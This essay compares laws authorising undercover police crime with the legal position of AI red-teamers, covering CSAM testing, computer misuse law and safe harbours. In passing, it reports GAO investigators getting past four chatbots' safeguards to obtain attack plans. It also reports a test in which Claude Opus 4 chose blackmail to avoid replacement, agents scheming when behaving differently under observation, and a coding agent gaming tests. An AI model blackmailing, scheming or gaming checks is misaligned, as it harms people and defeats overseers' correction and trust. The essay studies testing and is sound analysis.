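# Authorised crime by undercover agents and authorised red-teaming of AI systems: the rules compared

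## What is being compared

In undercover policing, an officer or informant hides both identity and purpose from the people under investigation. Some of this work involves acts that the criminal law forbids, such as buying drugs or paying a bribe. Several states allow such acts under set conditions but forbid officers and informants to push other people into crime. Red-teaming is testing an AI system by deliberately trying to make it fail or produce prohibited outputs, meaning content or actions that the law or the developer's policy forbids. In both practices, someone does a forbidden thing to find out about or prevent something worse, and somebody has to decide when that is acceptable.

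Operation Greylord, an FBI investigation of the courts of Cook County, Illinois, shows the problem in policing. Lawyers were paying judges to let their clients off. In March 1980 the FBI moved an agent with an Illinois law licence to Chicago to pose as a defence lawyer. Agents then brought invented cases before the courts and lied about them under oath, which would be perjury for anyone else. Judge Easterbrook recounts in *U.S. v. Murphy* (1985) that one of the judges, John Murphy, faced charges of taking bribes in hundreds of cases, from drunk driving to felony theft, and that some of his convictions rested on the staged cases. Murphy argued on appeal that a government which commits crimes cannot prosecute them in others. The court disagreed, reasoning that agents may have to take part in bribery because it is secret and leaves no victim to complain. The Illinois State Bar Association says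 15 judges and 49 lawyers went to prison as a result of the operation.

In the AI case, investigators from the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, covertly put requests to Claude, Grok, ChatGPT and Gemini in spring 2026. Two of the four supplied information for building and detonating a bomb meant to cause mass casualties, and the other two supplied information for attacking the electrical grid, according to GAO's *Covert Testing Used Common Platforms to Create Viable Attack Plans* (2026). Every platform's safeguards reacted at some point, for instance by refusing a request or suspending the account, but the investigators got past them each time. Each platform produced a plan in under 12 hours. Someone who made the same requests intending to use the answers would be preparing an attack.

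### Who takes part

Each practice has an authoriser, an agent or tester, a target, and third parties who have not agreed to it. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO) worked covertly, but many tests are cooperative. Staff of the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the US Department of Energy responsible for nuclear weapons, spent a year red-teaming Claude in a secure environment. They then helped Claude's developer, Anthropic, build a classifier that automatically flags worrying conversations about nuclear weapons.

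| | Operation Greylord | GAO's covert tests | NNSA's tests of Claude |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authoriser | FBI headquarters and the Justice Department | GAO, reporting to a member of Congress | Anthropic and the US government |
| Agent or tester | FBI agents posing as lawyers and defendants | GAO investigators | NNSA staff |
| Target | Judges and lawyers | Four AI platforms | Claude models |
| Third parties | Other people with cases in the same courts | A hotel, a convention centre and substations named in the plans | Users whose conversations the filter now screens |

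The harm to third parties can be small but real. In a preliminary trial on synthetic prompts, Anthropic's filter caught 94.8% of weapons queries with no false alarms, but on live traffic it wrongly flagged some conversations about events in the Middle East.

The cases also differ in who knows about them. Greylord depended on secrecy, but the Justice Department insisted that someone in the state government be told, because agents with law licences would be presenting false testimony to judges. Terrence Hake, who was a prosecutor in those courts before joining the FBI, writes in *Operation Greylord* (2017) that the FBI's side chose to trust the governor and then the county's chief prosecutor. Too much secrecy also causes problems. In a German scandal that the legal scholar Erin Murphy retells in Jotwell, a journal of reviews of legal scholarship, several police agencies had infiltrated the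 same organisation without knowing of each other, and had spent most of their time studying one another. In a milder case at Anthropic, the new nuclear filter flagged the company's own red-teamers, who did not know it was running.

The biggest difference is in the target. A human target answers for his own conduct, and Judge Murphy could go to prison for his. A model cannot be imprisoned, and the consequences of a bad result fall on its developer, who has to repair the system or explain it.

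### Why officers take part in crime

Elizabeth Joh's *Breaking the Law to Enforce It* (2009) defines authorised criminality as the practice of permitting covert officers to engage in conduct that would be criminal outside the investigation. This excludes much undercover work, such as only watching and listening, or playing a drunk with an exposed wallet to attract thieves. Staging a fake murder to impress a suspect may be unsavoury, but it is also excluded because it breaks no law. Crimes that a "rogue cop" commits for private ends are excluded because they are not authorised.

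Joh gives two main reasons for authorising crime, the second of which has two parts. It is more convenient to count those parts separately, as Erin Murphy's review does, which makes three reasons.

Officers may commit a crime to give a suspect an opportunity to commit one. They buy drugs from a willing seller, or in a "reverse sting" they supply the drugs themselves. In one case, a government agent gave the defendant a chemical needed to make methamphetamine, and the US Supreme Court accepted this as a permissible way to investigate.

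Undercover officers may also commit crimes to keep a false identity. Criminals test newcomers by inviting them to break the law, and refusing can end the investigation or put the officer in danger. An Ohio court accepted that an agent may smoke marijuana for this reason. Officers can avoid taking part by other means, such as claiming to be due at work or accusing the dealer of being the informer, though Joh thinks these tactics suit brief encounters better than long assignments.

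Undercover agents may also commit crimes to gain access, even when nobody doubts their cover. An officer may have to do so to rise far enough in a criminal organisation to meet the people who run it.

Joh's main complaint is that US law hardly regulates undercover officers' participation in crime. Prosecutors almost never charge the officers. If they did, the officers could usually invoke the public authority defence, which justifies otherwise criminal acts done for law enforcement. Courts tend to call the practice necessary without weighing its harms. Joh's list of harms includes damage to the officers, some of whom come to believe in their own cover, and "crime amplification", in which an operation produces crime that would not otherwise have happened. For example, a police-run market for stolen goods may tempt people whom nobody was investigating. Joh proposes modest remedies, including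 regular public reporting on how often officers take part in crime and written guidelines inside police departments.

The article describes American police in 2009, and other countries have gone further, some by statute. Its evidence is also thin, as Joh concedes, because nobody collected systematic figures and researchers had to rely on reported cases, press coverage and memoirs. It explains well why officers commit authorised crimes but is a poor guide to how often they do.

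Two of the three reasons, opportunity and cover, carry over well to AI testing. A red-teamer's request or test scenario gives the model an opportunity to do wrong, and the tester needs cover because a model that recognises a test may behave better than usual. *AutoHoney*, a 2026 paper that placed traps for misbehaving AI agents in real software projects, found that awareness of being tested typically suppressed the bad behaviour. Access carries over less well, because a developer can give testers its model and only an outsider such as GAO has to worry about losing an account.

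### Red-teaming and three classes of prohibited output

*Red Teaming in the Public Interest* (2025) explains that the term "red-teaming" came to AI from the military and cybersecurity, where it meant looking for problems in a plan, an organisation or a technical system. Ofcom, the UK's communications regulator, describes AI red-teaming as "attacking" a model with a range of prompts to see whether it can generate harmful content. Developers look for more kinds of problems. OpenAI's *Red teaming*, a guide for people who build on the company's models, covers unsafe, insecure or "policy-violating" behaviour, which includes things that no law forbids.

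What a tester risks depends on what forbids the output, and it helps to sort prohibited outputs into three classes.

Some outputs are illegal to create. The main example is child sexual abuse material (CSAM), which is generally a crime to make or possess, with few exceptions for testing. A tester who gets a model to produce CSAM can therefore commit an offence. The legal scholar Riana Pfefferkorn told Tech Policy Press that red-teamers in this field work "with one hand tied behind their backs", while the people they are trying to stop accept no such limits. Arkansas has exempted adversarial testing from its own possession law, but stricter federal law still applies there. Guidance from the Tech Coalition, an industry body for child safety, asks for tests that reflect how real offenders behave "while remaining within applicable legal boundaries", two demands that are in tension. In the United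 Kingdom, ministers may now create a defence for authorised testers.

Other outputs are dangerous but lawful. GAO's attack plans are an example, since an auditor commits no crime merely by holding such a plan for a report. The line between lawful and unlawful outputs is not always clear. Nuclear physics is used in power stations as well as bombs, and most questions about it are innocent, but some of the answers are state secrets. That is partly why NNSA staff did the testing themselves and gave Anthropic only a list of warning signs, at a classification level the company could receive.

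Some of the AI behaviour that testers look for breaks only a contract or a developer's policy. *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (2026) offers an example in its study of reward hacking, in which a model satisfies the measure of success without properly doing the task. A coding agent that reports "all tests pass" after gaming the tests has normally broken no criminal law, though its operator would never have accepted what it did. Testers usually need only the developer's permission to look for this sort of failure.

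An output can change class when it crosses a border or when a legislature changes the law, so a permission that is adequate for a test in one place may give no protection for the same test elsewhere.

### Capability tests and propensity tests

Tests also differ in purpose. A capability test measures what the strongest attempt can get a system to do, while a propensity test measures what the system tends to do in ordinary or specified conditions.

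GAO ran a capability test, or something close to one. It showed that a determined user could get an attack plan. A single success is enough to show that, while failed attempts would have proved much less. The result does not measure how often ordinary users receive such plans. The investigators used only common methods, so their findings are best read as a minimum, because a more skilled tester might have got further.

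The best-known recent propensity test involved blackmail. Fortune (2025) reported that testers gave Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 a fictional scenario in which it was about to be replaced by a new model and knew of an engineer's affair. The testers left it only two real options, accepting shutdown or attempting blackmail, and in most runs it chose blackmail. Anthropic's safety report added that the model generally preferred ethical means of preserving itself when it had any. The test is therefore evidence of how the model behaves when it has no such means, and much weaker evidence of how it would behave at work in an office. Anthropic has since reported substantial progress on the original blackmail tests.

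A trap need not be elaborate to bring out such behaviour. *AutoHoney* gave models goals that conflicted with their assigned work, and found that even a goal as arbitrary as promoting mechanical pencils led to substantial scheming. Having any goal at all mattered, as did the severity of the threat to it and the breadth of the task. But the researchers supplied the goal, so the results don't show what a model would do without one.

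Asking a model what it intends also doesn't establish what it will do. *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* warns developers against treating a stated refusal as evidence of how a model will behave as an agent. In that study, however, two Claude models reported the conflict built into their tasks in 238 of 240 episodes.

Inducement is the pressure or reward that an agent uses to bring about an act. It is the method of a capability test, so a tester who holds back has done the job badly. In a propensity test, however, inducement that goes beyond the conditions under study makes the result unreliable.

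### Authorisation and instigation

Undercover work raises two questions that are easily confused. Authorisation is about when an officer or tester may do what the rules otherwise forbid. Instigation is about whether they caused a wrong that the target would not otherwise have committed, or only provided an opportunity for it.

The law treats the officer's liability and the target's defences as separate questions, and Joh discusses them under separate headings. Entrapment, the doctrine that gives a defendant a remedy when the state instigated the offence, does not punish the officer. When security specialists began setting up "honeypots", decoy computers that attract hackers, many worried that they would be guilty of entrapment. O'Reilly's *Entrapment*, a chapter in a technical book on the subject, explained that entrapment is a defence to a conviction and "not a basis for criminal liability".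 Another defence makes the separation less clear, because it lets a target benefit from the agent's conduct, whatever the target was already inclined to do. Under this defence, which a federal appeals court distinguished from entrapment in *United States v. Kaminski*, a 1983 arson case, the government's own misconduct can violate the defendant's right to due process. By Joh's account, it rarely succeeds.

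The same distinction, between needing authorisation and instigating a crime, applies to Joh's reasons why undercover officers take part in crime. An officer who smokes marijuana to keep a cover, or steals to rise in a gang, needs authorisation but may not have instigated anything. An officer who supplies a chemical to a drug maker also needs authorisation, and may have instigated the drug maker's crime. An officer can also instigate a crime without committing an authorised one, by badgering a reluctant person until they give in.

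Each question has a counterpart in AI testing. A tester who checks whether a model will produce CSAM faces the question of authorisation, however readily the model complies. The blackmail test raised little question of authorisation, because the engineer and the affair were fictional, but it raised a serious question of instigation, because the testers had removed the model's alternatives to blackmail. A court that finds entrapment lets the defendant go, whereas testers who induce a behaviour cannot infer from it how the model ordinarily behaves. The result may still be useful if they describe it as a result about extreme conditions.

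Nobody appears to have published a comparison of undercover policing with AI red-teaming, but there is some related work. *Entrapment, Temptation, and Virtue Testing*, a 2022 philosophy paper, classifies cases in which an "agent" entraps, tempts or tests a "target", leaving open whether the agent acts permissibly. *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* uses criminology to explain why AI models cheat. Pfefferkorn, in a New York Times essay summarised by Newser, likens AI testers to the good-faith security researchers whom the US Justice Department moved to protect in 2022. That analogy works well for authorisation but less well for instigation, because a security flaw normally exists before the researcher arrives, whereas a test scenario may have produced the behaviour it records.

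## The statutes and guidelines that authorise undercover crime

The United Kingdom, Canada and Australia have each passed a statute that lets undercover officers and informants commit crimes under set conditions. The FBI works under guidelines from the US Attorney General, and Germany has a narrow statutory rule that helps investigators enter closed forums where people trade child abuse images. All five countries have rules on who may authorise a crime and on what grounds. Only Australia and the United States also require the authorising official to consider, before the operation starts, whether it might instigate a crime.

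### The United Kingdom

In British law, a covert human intelligence source (CHIS) is an informant or undercover officer who covertly uses a relationship to obtain information. For decades, British agencies let some of these sources take part in crime without a clear statutory power to authorise it. The *Covert Human Intelligence Sources (Criminal Conduct) Act 2021* created that power by adding section 29B to the Regulation of Investigatory Powers Act 2000. The new section introduced the criminal conduct authorisation, which permits a source to commit specified crimes.

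A source who is going to break the law needs two permissions. An ordinary authorisation under section 29 covers the covert relationship but cannot cover crime, so the agency must add a criminal conduct authorisation, either at the same time or later. If the ordinary authorisation ends, the criminal conduct authorisation ends too. Only designated officials in listed bodies can grant a criminal conduct authorisation. The list includes every police force, the intelligence services, the armed forces, the Environment Agency, the Food Standards Agency and the Gambling Commission.

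The official must believe that the crime is necessary in the interests of national security or the country's economic well-being, or to prevent or detect crime or prevent disorder. They must also believe that it is proportionate to what it is meant to achieve. In deciding both points, they "must take into account" whether lawful conduct could reasonably achieve the same thing. An official who has considered a lawful method and has reasons for rejecting it can still authorise the crime.

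The Act requires only that the official "believes" the crime to be necessary and proportionate. The Home Office's *Covert Human Intelligence Sources revised code of practice* (2022), which agencies have a legal duty to take into account, adds that the belief must be reasonable. Under the Code, officials should ask whether the crime is part of an effort to prevent or detect something more serious, and whether the likely benefit to the public outweighs the likely harm. The seriousness of the investigation isn't enough by itself. Applicants must present the case fairly, including any information that weakens it, and officials may not authorise their own activities.

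The Home Office also wants each permission to be specific. The source has to understand which crimes it covers, and that going further may lead to prosecution. A written authorisation lasts up to 12 months and an urgent oral one 72 hours, but the official should cancel either as soon as the source has done what was authorised. If legal advice can't settle whether the planned conduct is a crime, the official may still authorise it, and the authorisation applies to the extent that the conduct turns out to be criminal.

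Within seven days, the official must notify a Judicial Commissioner, a serving or former senior judge who helps to oversee the use of investigatory powers. The notice must set out the grounds and specify the conduct, but the source can commit the crime as soon as the official has signed. The Commissioner cannot veto the authorisation. If the Commissioner raises concerns, the official consults someone more senior, decides what to do and reports the decision back. The same Code has a stronger check for long deployments than for crimes, because a Judicial Commissioner must give approval before an undercover officer's deployment goes beyond 12 months.

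Section 27 of the 2000 Act makes conduct within a valid authorisation "lawful for all purposes". The source has committed no crime, and a person harmed by the conduct generally cannot sue over it. Parliament made one exception in 2021, so that victims can still claim from the state's compensation scheme for criminal injuries. The protection does not cover crimes that go beyond the authorisation or are unconnected with the investigation, and it does not apply if the authorisation fails the statutory tests. A source who has to commit an unforeseen crime to keep their cover may still be criminally liable, though other defences may be available.

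### The argument over a list of banned crimes

Section 29B does not rule out any crime, however serious. Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights objected to this in its November 2020 report on the bill. It wanted an express ban on the most serious offences, such as murder, torture and rape, and pointed to other countries that had set such limits.

Ministers replied that a published list would help gangs unmask sources, because a gang could ask a suspected informant to commit a listed crime and see whether he refused. Ministers also argued that no list was necessary, because public authorities must already comply with the Human Rights Act, which protects life and forbids torture.

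These replies don't fit together well. If the Human Rights Act already prevents officials from authorising murder or torture, a gang can learn from the Act that those crimes are off limits. The committee also noted that the government's memorandum on the bill had argued that the state would often not be responsible under human rights law for a source's crimes, for instance where the aim was to disrupt them. If so, the Act is a weaker limit than ministers suggested. The worry about gangs is stronger for lesser crimes, since a gang could learn a lot from a ban on all drug dealing or all theft, but nobody was proposing that. Canada has had a short published list of very serious prohibited acts since 2002.

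The committee also thought some of the grounds too broad, doubted that bodies such as the Food Standards Agency needed the power, and wanted stronger protection for children and independent approval before a crime took place. The government kept the grounds and the list of bodies, and maintained that the authorising official, who knows the source and the operation, is the right person to decide. On its way through Parliament, the bill gained the seven-day notice and a rule that officials may authorise crime by a source under 18 only in exceptional circumstances, when they can foresee no harm to the child. Ministers can prohibit particular conduct by order, so they could still create a list of banned crimes without a new Act.

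### Canada

In *R. v. Campbell and Shirose*, a 1999 case about a reverse drug sting, the Supreme Court of Canada held that the police have no general immunity for crimes they commit while investigating. It added that any immunity was for Parliament to define. Parliament responded with sections 25.1 to 25.4 of the *Criminal Code* (1985), which came into force in February 2002. In its annual report for 2024, the RCMP, Canada's national police force, traces the present rules to that judgment.

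Canada approves the officer more than the crime. A minister personally designates officers who may break the law, based on their duties in general rather than any particular investigation. The minister can designate a police officer only if a civilian body can review that officer's conduct. In an emergency, a senior official can designate an officer for up to 48 hours.

A designated officer may commit what would otherwise be an offence if she believes on reasonable grounds that doing so is "reasonable and proportional in the circumstances" compared with the crime under investigation. She usually makes this judgement alone, and must consider the nature of the act and of the investigation, and whether she could reasonably do her job by other means.

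A designated officer needs written permission from a senior official if the act is likely to cause the loss of property or serious damage to it, or if she tells somebody else to commit the crime. She can go ahead without permission if getting it is not feasible and the act is necessary to protect someone's life or a covert identity, or to save evidence from imminent destruction. The rule on telling somebody else to commit the crime matters for informants, who cannot be designated themselves and are protected only when they act at an officer's direction.

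However important the investigation is, the scheme never justifies causing death or bodily harm intentionally or through criminal negligence, wilfully attempting to obstruct justice, or conduct that would violate "the sexual integrity of an individual". It also excludes drug offences, which have separate regulations.

The reporting duties cover only some authorised crimes. An officer must file a written report after an act that needed written permission, or would have needed it if the situation had not been urgent. Anyone who lost property as a result must be told within a year, unless the minister allows a delay, for example to protect an investigation. The minister publishes annual figures on those acts and on emergency designations. The figures leave out crimes that an officer commits on her own judgement, with no serious property damage and nobody acting on her instructions. Every figure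 in the RCMP's report for 2024 is zero, but officers could have committed any number of these unreported crimes that year.

### Australia

Australian federal law permits undercover crime in a controlled operation, an investigation in which named participants are authorised in advance to break the law. Part IAB of the *Crimes Act 1914* sets out the rules in far more detail than the British or Canadian statutes do.

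The authorising official is a senior member of the Australian Federal Police, the national criminal intelligence agency or the National Anti-Corruption Commission. If police officers are likely to infiltrate an organised criminal group for more than seven days, the operation counts as "major", and only the police Commissioner or a Deputy Commissioner can approve it. The written authority must identify each participant, by a code name if necessary. It must also describe the kind of unlawful conduct officers may engage in and the *particular* conduct each civilian may engage in. It lasts up to three months. A member of the Administrative Review Tribunal, which is outside the police, must approve any extension. Each extension can last up to three months, and the total period cannot exceed 24 months.

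Before signing, the official must be satisfied on reasonable grounds that eight conditions are met. There must be a serious offence, normally one that carries at least three years in prison, and the suspected crime must justify the operation. The participants' own lawbreaking must be as limited as an effective operation allows, and someone must be able to account for it afterwards. Police must, as far as possible, control any illicit goods when the operation ends, except in online operations. A civilian may not do a job that an officer could do adequately. The remaining two conditions concern harm and inducement.

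The condition on harm forbids conduct that would seriously endanger anyone's health or safety, cause death or serious injury, involve a sexual offence against a person, or cause significant loss of property. However, the official need only consider the "direct and reasonably foreseeable consequences" of what participants do, and a consequence is not direct if someone else's conduct intervenes. The condition therefore leaves out most of the harm that results when police give criminals something useful, because that harm comes from what the criminals do with it.

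The ban on sexual offences deliberately does not cover handling child abuse material or helping other people to handle it, which leaves another gap. An Australian officer can therefore have permission to pass on an abuse image of a real child in order to stay inside an abuse network.

A participant who stays within the authority is "not criminally responsible" for the offence, and the government covers any civil liability. The state must also compensate people whom the operation injures or whose property it seriously damages, unless they were committing crimes themselves. Agencies report every six months to the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who inspects their records. Disclosing information about an operation can be a crime punishable by up to ten years in prison, but people who report misconduct to the Ombudsman in good faith are exempt.

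Part IAB also lets police run a controlled operation as an "integrity test" of staff in certain law enforcement and border agencies. For these tests, the suspected offence need carry only 12 months in prison, but officials must still suspect an offence by a member of staff. They cannot use the power to test the honesty of staff they do not suspect, which is roughly what a propensity test does with an AI model.

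### The United States

The FBI "does not operate under a general statutory charter", as the Department of Justice Office of the Inspector General explained in *The Federal Bureau of Investigation's Compliance with the Attorney General's Investigative Guidelines* (2005). It follows guidelines that the Attorney General can revise without asking Congress. The department's guidelines on FBI undercover operations apply to all of the bureau's investigations except foreign intelligence and counterintelligence. The department's separate *Attorney General's Guidelines Regarding the Use of FBI Confidential Human Sources* (2006) cover informants.

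The American term for authorised criminality is "otherwise illegal activity". Under the undercover guidelines, an official may approve it when an FBI employee needs it to get necessary evidence that is not reasonably available otherwise, to maintain a cover, or to prevent death or serious injury. British law has no separate ground for maintaining a cover, so a British official has to connect the crime to a wider purpose such as detecting crime.

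The head of a local FBI office can approve minor crimes and some routine ones, such as buying stolen goods. A committee of FBI and Justice Department officials at headquarters reviews more serious proposals. The guidelines forbid illegal searches and wiretaps, and violence except in self-defence.

Approval doesn't change the criminal law, so an agent who faced charges would have to rely on the public authority defence. Suspects cannot enforce the guidelines in court, so compliance depends heavily on the FBI and the Justice Department, which oversees it. In 2005 the department's Office of the Inspector General found comparatively few breaches of the undercover guidelines but many failings in the FBI's handling of informants.

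### Germany

German law gives undercover officers no general permission to commit crimes. This caused a particular problem with online abuse forums, because some admit newcomers only after they upload abuse images, which the administrators knew police officers could not lawfully do.

In 2020 the German parliament added an exception to section 184b of the Criminal Code. It allows investigators to distribute child abuse images, and others to make them for that purpose, only if the images show no real event and were not made using a picture of a real child or adolescent. In practice this means computer-generated images. Investigating by other means must also be hopeless or considerably more difficult.

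Under section 110d of the Code of Criminal Procedure, a court must consent to the operation in writing and for a limited period, and the application must show that the officers have been thoroughly prepared. In an emergency a prosecutor can consent instead, but the operation must stop if the court does not agree within three working days.

Germany's system is the only one of the five that normally requires a judge's consent before the crime. It also requires that any material officers upload be fake, so that they do not circulate the record of a real child's abuse, whereas Australia allows the use of real material under general supervision. The German exception covers only official acts in criminal investigations, so a company cannot use it to test its own image generator.

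### Conditions on instigation

Australia has the most direct rule against inducement. An official must not approve an operation in which a person is likely to be "induced to commit" an offence they "would not otherwise have intended to commit". The rule protects everyone, not only the target, and covers any offence, however minor.

Under a second provision, participants lose their immunity if their conduct involves "intentionally inducing" such an offence. The official, who has time to think, faces a stricter standard and must refuse permission if inducement is merely likely. An officer who carelessly pushes a hesitant person into crime may therefore keep her immunity, even though the official should have refused to approve a plan that made this likely.

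Its weakness is that the official has to predict what the target would have intended if the police had stayed away. The prediction is easier when the target has already asked for drugs than when an officer plans to make the first approach.

The American conditions focus more on how the offer is designed. A section of the FBI's undercover guidelines, "Protecting Innocent Parties Against Entrapment", restricts operations that invite someone to commit a crime. The approving official must be satisfied that the illegality will be reasonably clear to the people approached, that the inducement is justifiable given the kind of crime, and that the operation can reasonably be expected to uncover illegal activity.

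The official must also have some reason for choosing these people. Either there are signs that they have committed, are committing or are likely to commit similar crimes, or the operation is designed so that the people it attracts are probably already willing. An undercover shop that buys stolen goods is meant to meet the second condition, because most of the people who sell to it have already stolen the goods. Such shops may still encourage new thefts, as Joh worries. The FBI director can waive the restrictions to protect life or prevent other serious harm.

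The first version of the guidelines, from 1981, already contained some of these ideas. The Department of Justice said at the time that its standards were "significantly more restrictive" than the law of entrapment. It makes sense for the guidelines to be stricter than the law, because courts judge instigation only afterwards, when a defendant raises it, and a rule that copied their minimum would leave officials no margin for error. An official can also check a written plan against much of the American list, which is harder to do with a rule about a stranger's intentions.

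The Department of Justice once had a stricter rule for informants. Its *Attorney General's 2002 Confidential Informant Guidelines* (2002) barred agencies from authorising an informant to start or instigate a plan to commit a crime. Informants give good reason for strictness because they often work for money or a lighter sentence, and so can gain from getting someone else to commit a crime. In 2006 the Attorney General issued new guidelines on human sources, which replaced the 2002 rules for the FBI.

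Section 29B of the British Act, the Code's chapter on authorising crime and Canada's sections 25.1 to 25.4 all lack a condition on instigation. An official in either country could still conclude that it is disproportionate to commit a crime to catch someone who would otherwise have done nothing. But officials don't have to consider this, and in both countries the main protection against instigation comes later, in court.

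### An invented case

Suppose an undercover officer, Anna, has spent two months with a people-smuggling gang when its leader asks her to supply six forged passports. She may find out who runs the routes if she agrees, but will probably lose his trust if she refuses.

In the United Kingdom, Anna has an ordinary authorisation for her covert relationships. A senior official would now consider whether supplying the six passports is necessary to detect or prevent crime, and whether surveillance or a plausible excuse might work instead. The official would also weigh the harm, and the passports would be much easier to justify if border officers knew to look for them than if they might disappear. The new authorisation would specify these passports and this gang, and it could also cover the colleagues who make the passports. Anna could hand them over the same day, before any judge had heard of the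 plan. If the leader then asked for driving licences as well, she would need to go back to the official.

In Canada, the minister may have designated Anna years earlier. She can decide for herself whether supplying the passports is reasonable and proportional, and she needs no permission for this particular crime. If she sends an informant to deliver them, she needs a senior official's written authorisation, because she is directing someone else to break the law. She could not supply them if doing so to help a man escape trial amounted to a wilful attempt to obstruct justice. If she delivers them herself and no property is at risk, the crime will not appear in the annual report.

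In Australia, Anna's two months inside the gang make this a major operation, so the request goes to the Commissioner or a Deputy Commissioner. People smuggling and forgery are on the list of serious matters that can justify such an operation. The authority must identify Anna and describe what she may do, and the plan must provide, as far as possible, for police to recover the passports. Separate rules on assumed identities cover Anna's own false passport.

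The condition on harm may protect people less than one would hope. If a customer travels on one of the passports and dies in an overcrowded boat, the death probably falls outside what the Commissioner must consider, because the smugglers' conduct intervened.

If the leader had instead only ever smuggled cigarettes, and Anna planned to suggest passports and talk him round over several weeks, an Australian official who knew of the plan would have to refuse it. Anna would have no immunity if she carried it out. In the United Kingdom and Canada, the plan would break no express condition of the authorising statute. These facts would count against it only if the official in London, or Anna herself in Ottawa, thought to consider them.

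The table sets out the five systems side by side.

| | United Kingdom | Canada | Australia | United States (FBI) | Germany (abuse forums only) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who authorises | Designated official in a listed public body | Minister designates the officer, who then usually decides alone | Senior official of one of three agencies; police chiefs for major police operations | Head of a local FBI office, or headquarters for serious cases | Court; prosecutor in an emergency |
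| Test | Necessary on a listed ground and proportionate; lawful alternatives considered | Reasonable and proportional compared with the crime under investigation | Eight conditions, including a serious offence and minimal lawbreaking | Needed for evidence, for cover or to prevent serious injury | Investigation otherwise hopeless or much harder |
| Absolute limits | None listed; Human Rights Act applies | Death, bodily harm, obstructing justice, violating sexual integrity | Death, serious injury, sexual offences against a person; handling abuse material allowed | Violence except in self-defence; illegal searches and wiretaps | No real event shown and no picture of a real child used |
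| Condition on instigation | None | None | No likely inducement of an offence not otherwise intended | Clear illegality, justifiable inducement, and a reason to choose the people approached | None |
| Legal effect | Lawful for all purposes, except for criminal injuries compensation | Justified, so no offence | No criminal responsibility; state covers civil liability | No statutory immunity | Offence does not apply |
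| Review | Notice to a Judicial Commissioner within seven days; inspections | Civilian review body; annual report on some acts | Six-monthly reports to the Ombudsman; inspections | Internal review; Inspector General | Court sets a time limit and decides on any extension |

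## The laws and permissions that govern AI red-teamers

One official can usually give an undercover officer permission to commit a crime, but no official can do this for an AI tester in the United States. A single test can break four sets of rules. Making or possessing the output may be a crime. The way the tester gets it may count as computer misuse, or as breaking a digital lock that copyright law protects. The test probably also breaks the developer's terms of service, unless the tester works for the developer or has its consent.

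The permissions differ in strength. A statutory exemption makes the conduct lawful. Under a charging policy, a government only instructs its prosecutors not to bring a case, and a later government can withdraw the instruction. A developer's promise not to sue or contract with a tester does not bind prosecutors.

### Criminal law on the output

US federal law on child sexual abuse material (CSAM) is the hardest case, because a tester can commit a crime just by running the test. Riana Pfefferkorn of Stanford University explained in an interview, *The Policy Implications of Grok's 'Mass Digital Undressing Spree'* (Hendrix, 2026), that anyone who prompts a model for such an image is technically requesting the production of child pornography, the term the statutes still use. If the model complies, the tester also possesses the image. Federal law has no exemption for people who do this to make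 a model safer.

The US Supreme Court held in the early 2000s that the First Amendment protects computer-generated sexual images of children if no real child appears in them, unless they are obscene. Prosecutors have used a separate law on obscene images against wholly synthetic material in at least half a dozen cases that Pfefferkorn has seen. Altering a picture of a real, identifiable child to make CSAM has been a federal crime for about 30 years, and appeals courts have mostly refused to protect such images. The distinction doesn't help testers much, since they can't be sure which kind of image a model will produce, and it may produce explicit material that nobody asked for.

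In 2025, Pfefferkorn and her Stanford colleagues found widespread fear of this risk. Employees worry about going to prison for doing their jobs, and companies worry about prosecution and bad publicity. Section 230, which shields online platforms from much liability for what their users post, doesn't apply to federal crimes.

Testers can learn something without making an illegal image. *How Congress Could Stifle The Onslaught of AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material* (Mithani, 2025) describes the reasoning of Thorn, a nonprofit that builds child-protection technology, that a model able to depict both children and nude adults can combine the two. It also describes early results from Elissa Redmiles, a computer scientist at Georgetown University, and an international team, who automatically removed about 94% of the training data for one concept, such as children. Their model could still draw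 a child wearing glasses. Cleaning the training data may therefore not be enough, so developers have reason to test the finished model too.

Red-teamers can also work lawfully through a partner with authority to handle the material. According to Mithani, the only group with such authority from the federal government is the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, which receives reports of CSAM from technology companies. Thorn's engineers have to wait for feedback from authorised partners, which slows them down. David Rust-Smith, one of the engineers, said Thorn would do more red-teaming itself if it could, but "there's so much uncertainty around which parts of this are risky".

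Meta, Microsoft and others nonetheless committed in 2024 to Thorn's Safety by Design principles, which include red-teaming for AI-generated CSAM. Anthropic told Mithani that in-house experts test for child sexual exploitation material, but did not describe their methods. Few companies discuss this work in public, so outsiders can't tell how much of it happens or how close it comes to breaking the law.

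Arkansas exempts adversarial testing by statute, which is the strongest kind of permission, but the exemption cannot override federal law or other states' laws. OpenAI's *Protecting Children in the Age of Generative AI* (2026) cites a count by the campaign group Enough Abuse, which found that 45 states had laws against AI-generated or computer-edited CSAM by August 2025. A company with testers in several states could need an exemption in each of them as well as a federal one.

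### Computer misuse law

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main US law against hacking, forbids people to access a computer without authorisation or beyond the access they have. Prosecutors can enforce it, and companies can sue under it. It is unclear whether the Act covers someone who talks a chatbot into breaking its rules. Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024), in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, treat lawsuits as a real threat to testers. They point out that when the New York Times sued OpenAI, the company alleged that the newspaper's research into its model amounted to hacking.

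In 2022 the US Justice Department told federal prosecutors that they "should decline prosecution" under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) when the conduct was good-faith security research. The policy defines this as accessing a computer solely to test, investigate or correct a security flaw, in a way designed to avoid harming anyone. The researcher must also use the results mainly to promote security or safety.

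The policy gives testers useful but weak protection. It expressly creates no legal right, so a tester could not enforce it in court. It doesn't stop a developer from suing, or a state prosecutor from bringing charges under state law. It also covers only security flaws. Harley Geiger and Tanvi Chopra of the Center for Cybersecurity Policy note that AI researchers look for many other problems, such as inaccuracy, discrimination and synthetic intimate images, and that existing protections may not reach this work. A chatbot that helps plan a bombing, as in GAO's tests, is plainly unsafe, but lawyers could argue about whether it has a "security flaw".

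New state laws on AI haven't filled the gap. *What Ten State AI Bills Mean for Security Research*, an August 2026 analysis by campaigners for security researchers, examined ten bills in seven states. Four of the bills had become law. The bills regulate large AI developers and don't make researchers liable, but none has a safe harbour for good-faith research that uses a frontier model. Connecticut's law is the most helpful, because it defines a "cyberattack" as access "without authorization" or beyond the access granted, so authorised tests don't count. The analysis infers that the other laws may give developers a reason to refuse any request that resembles hacking.

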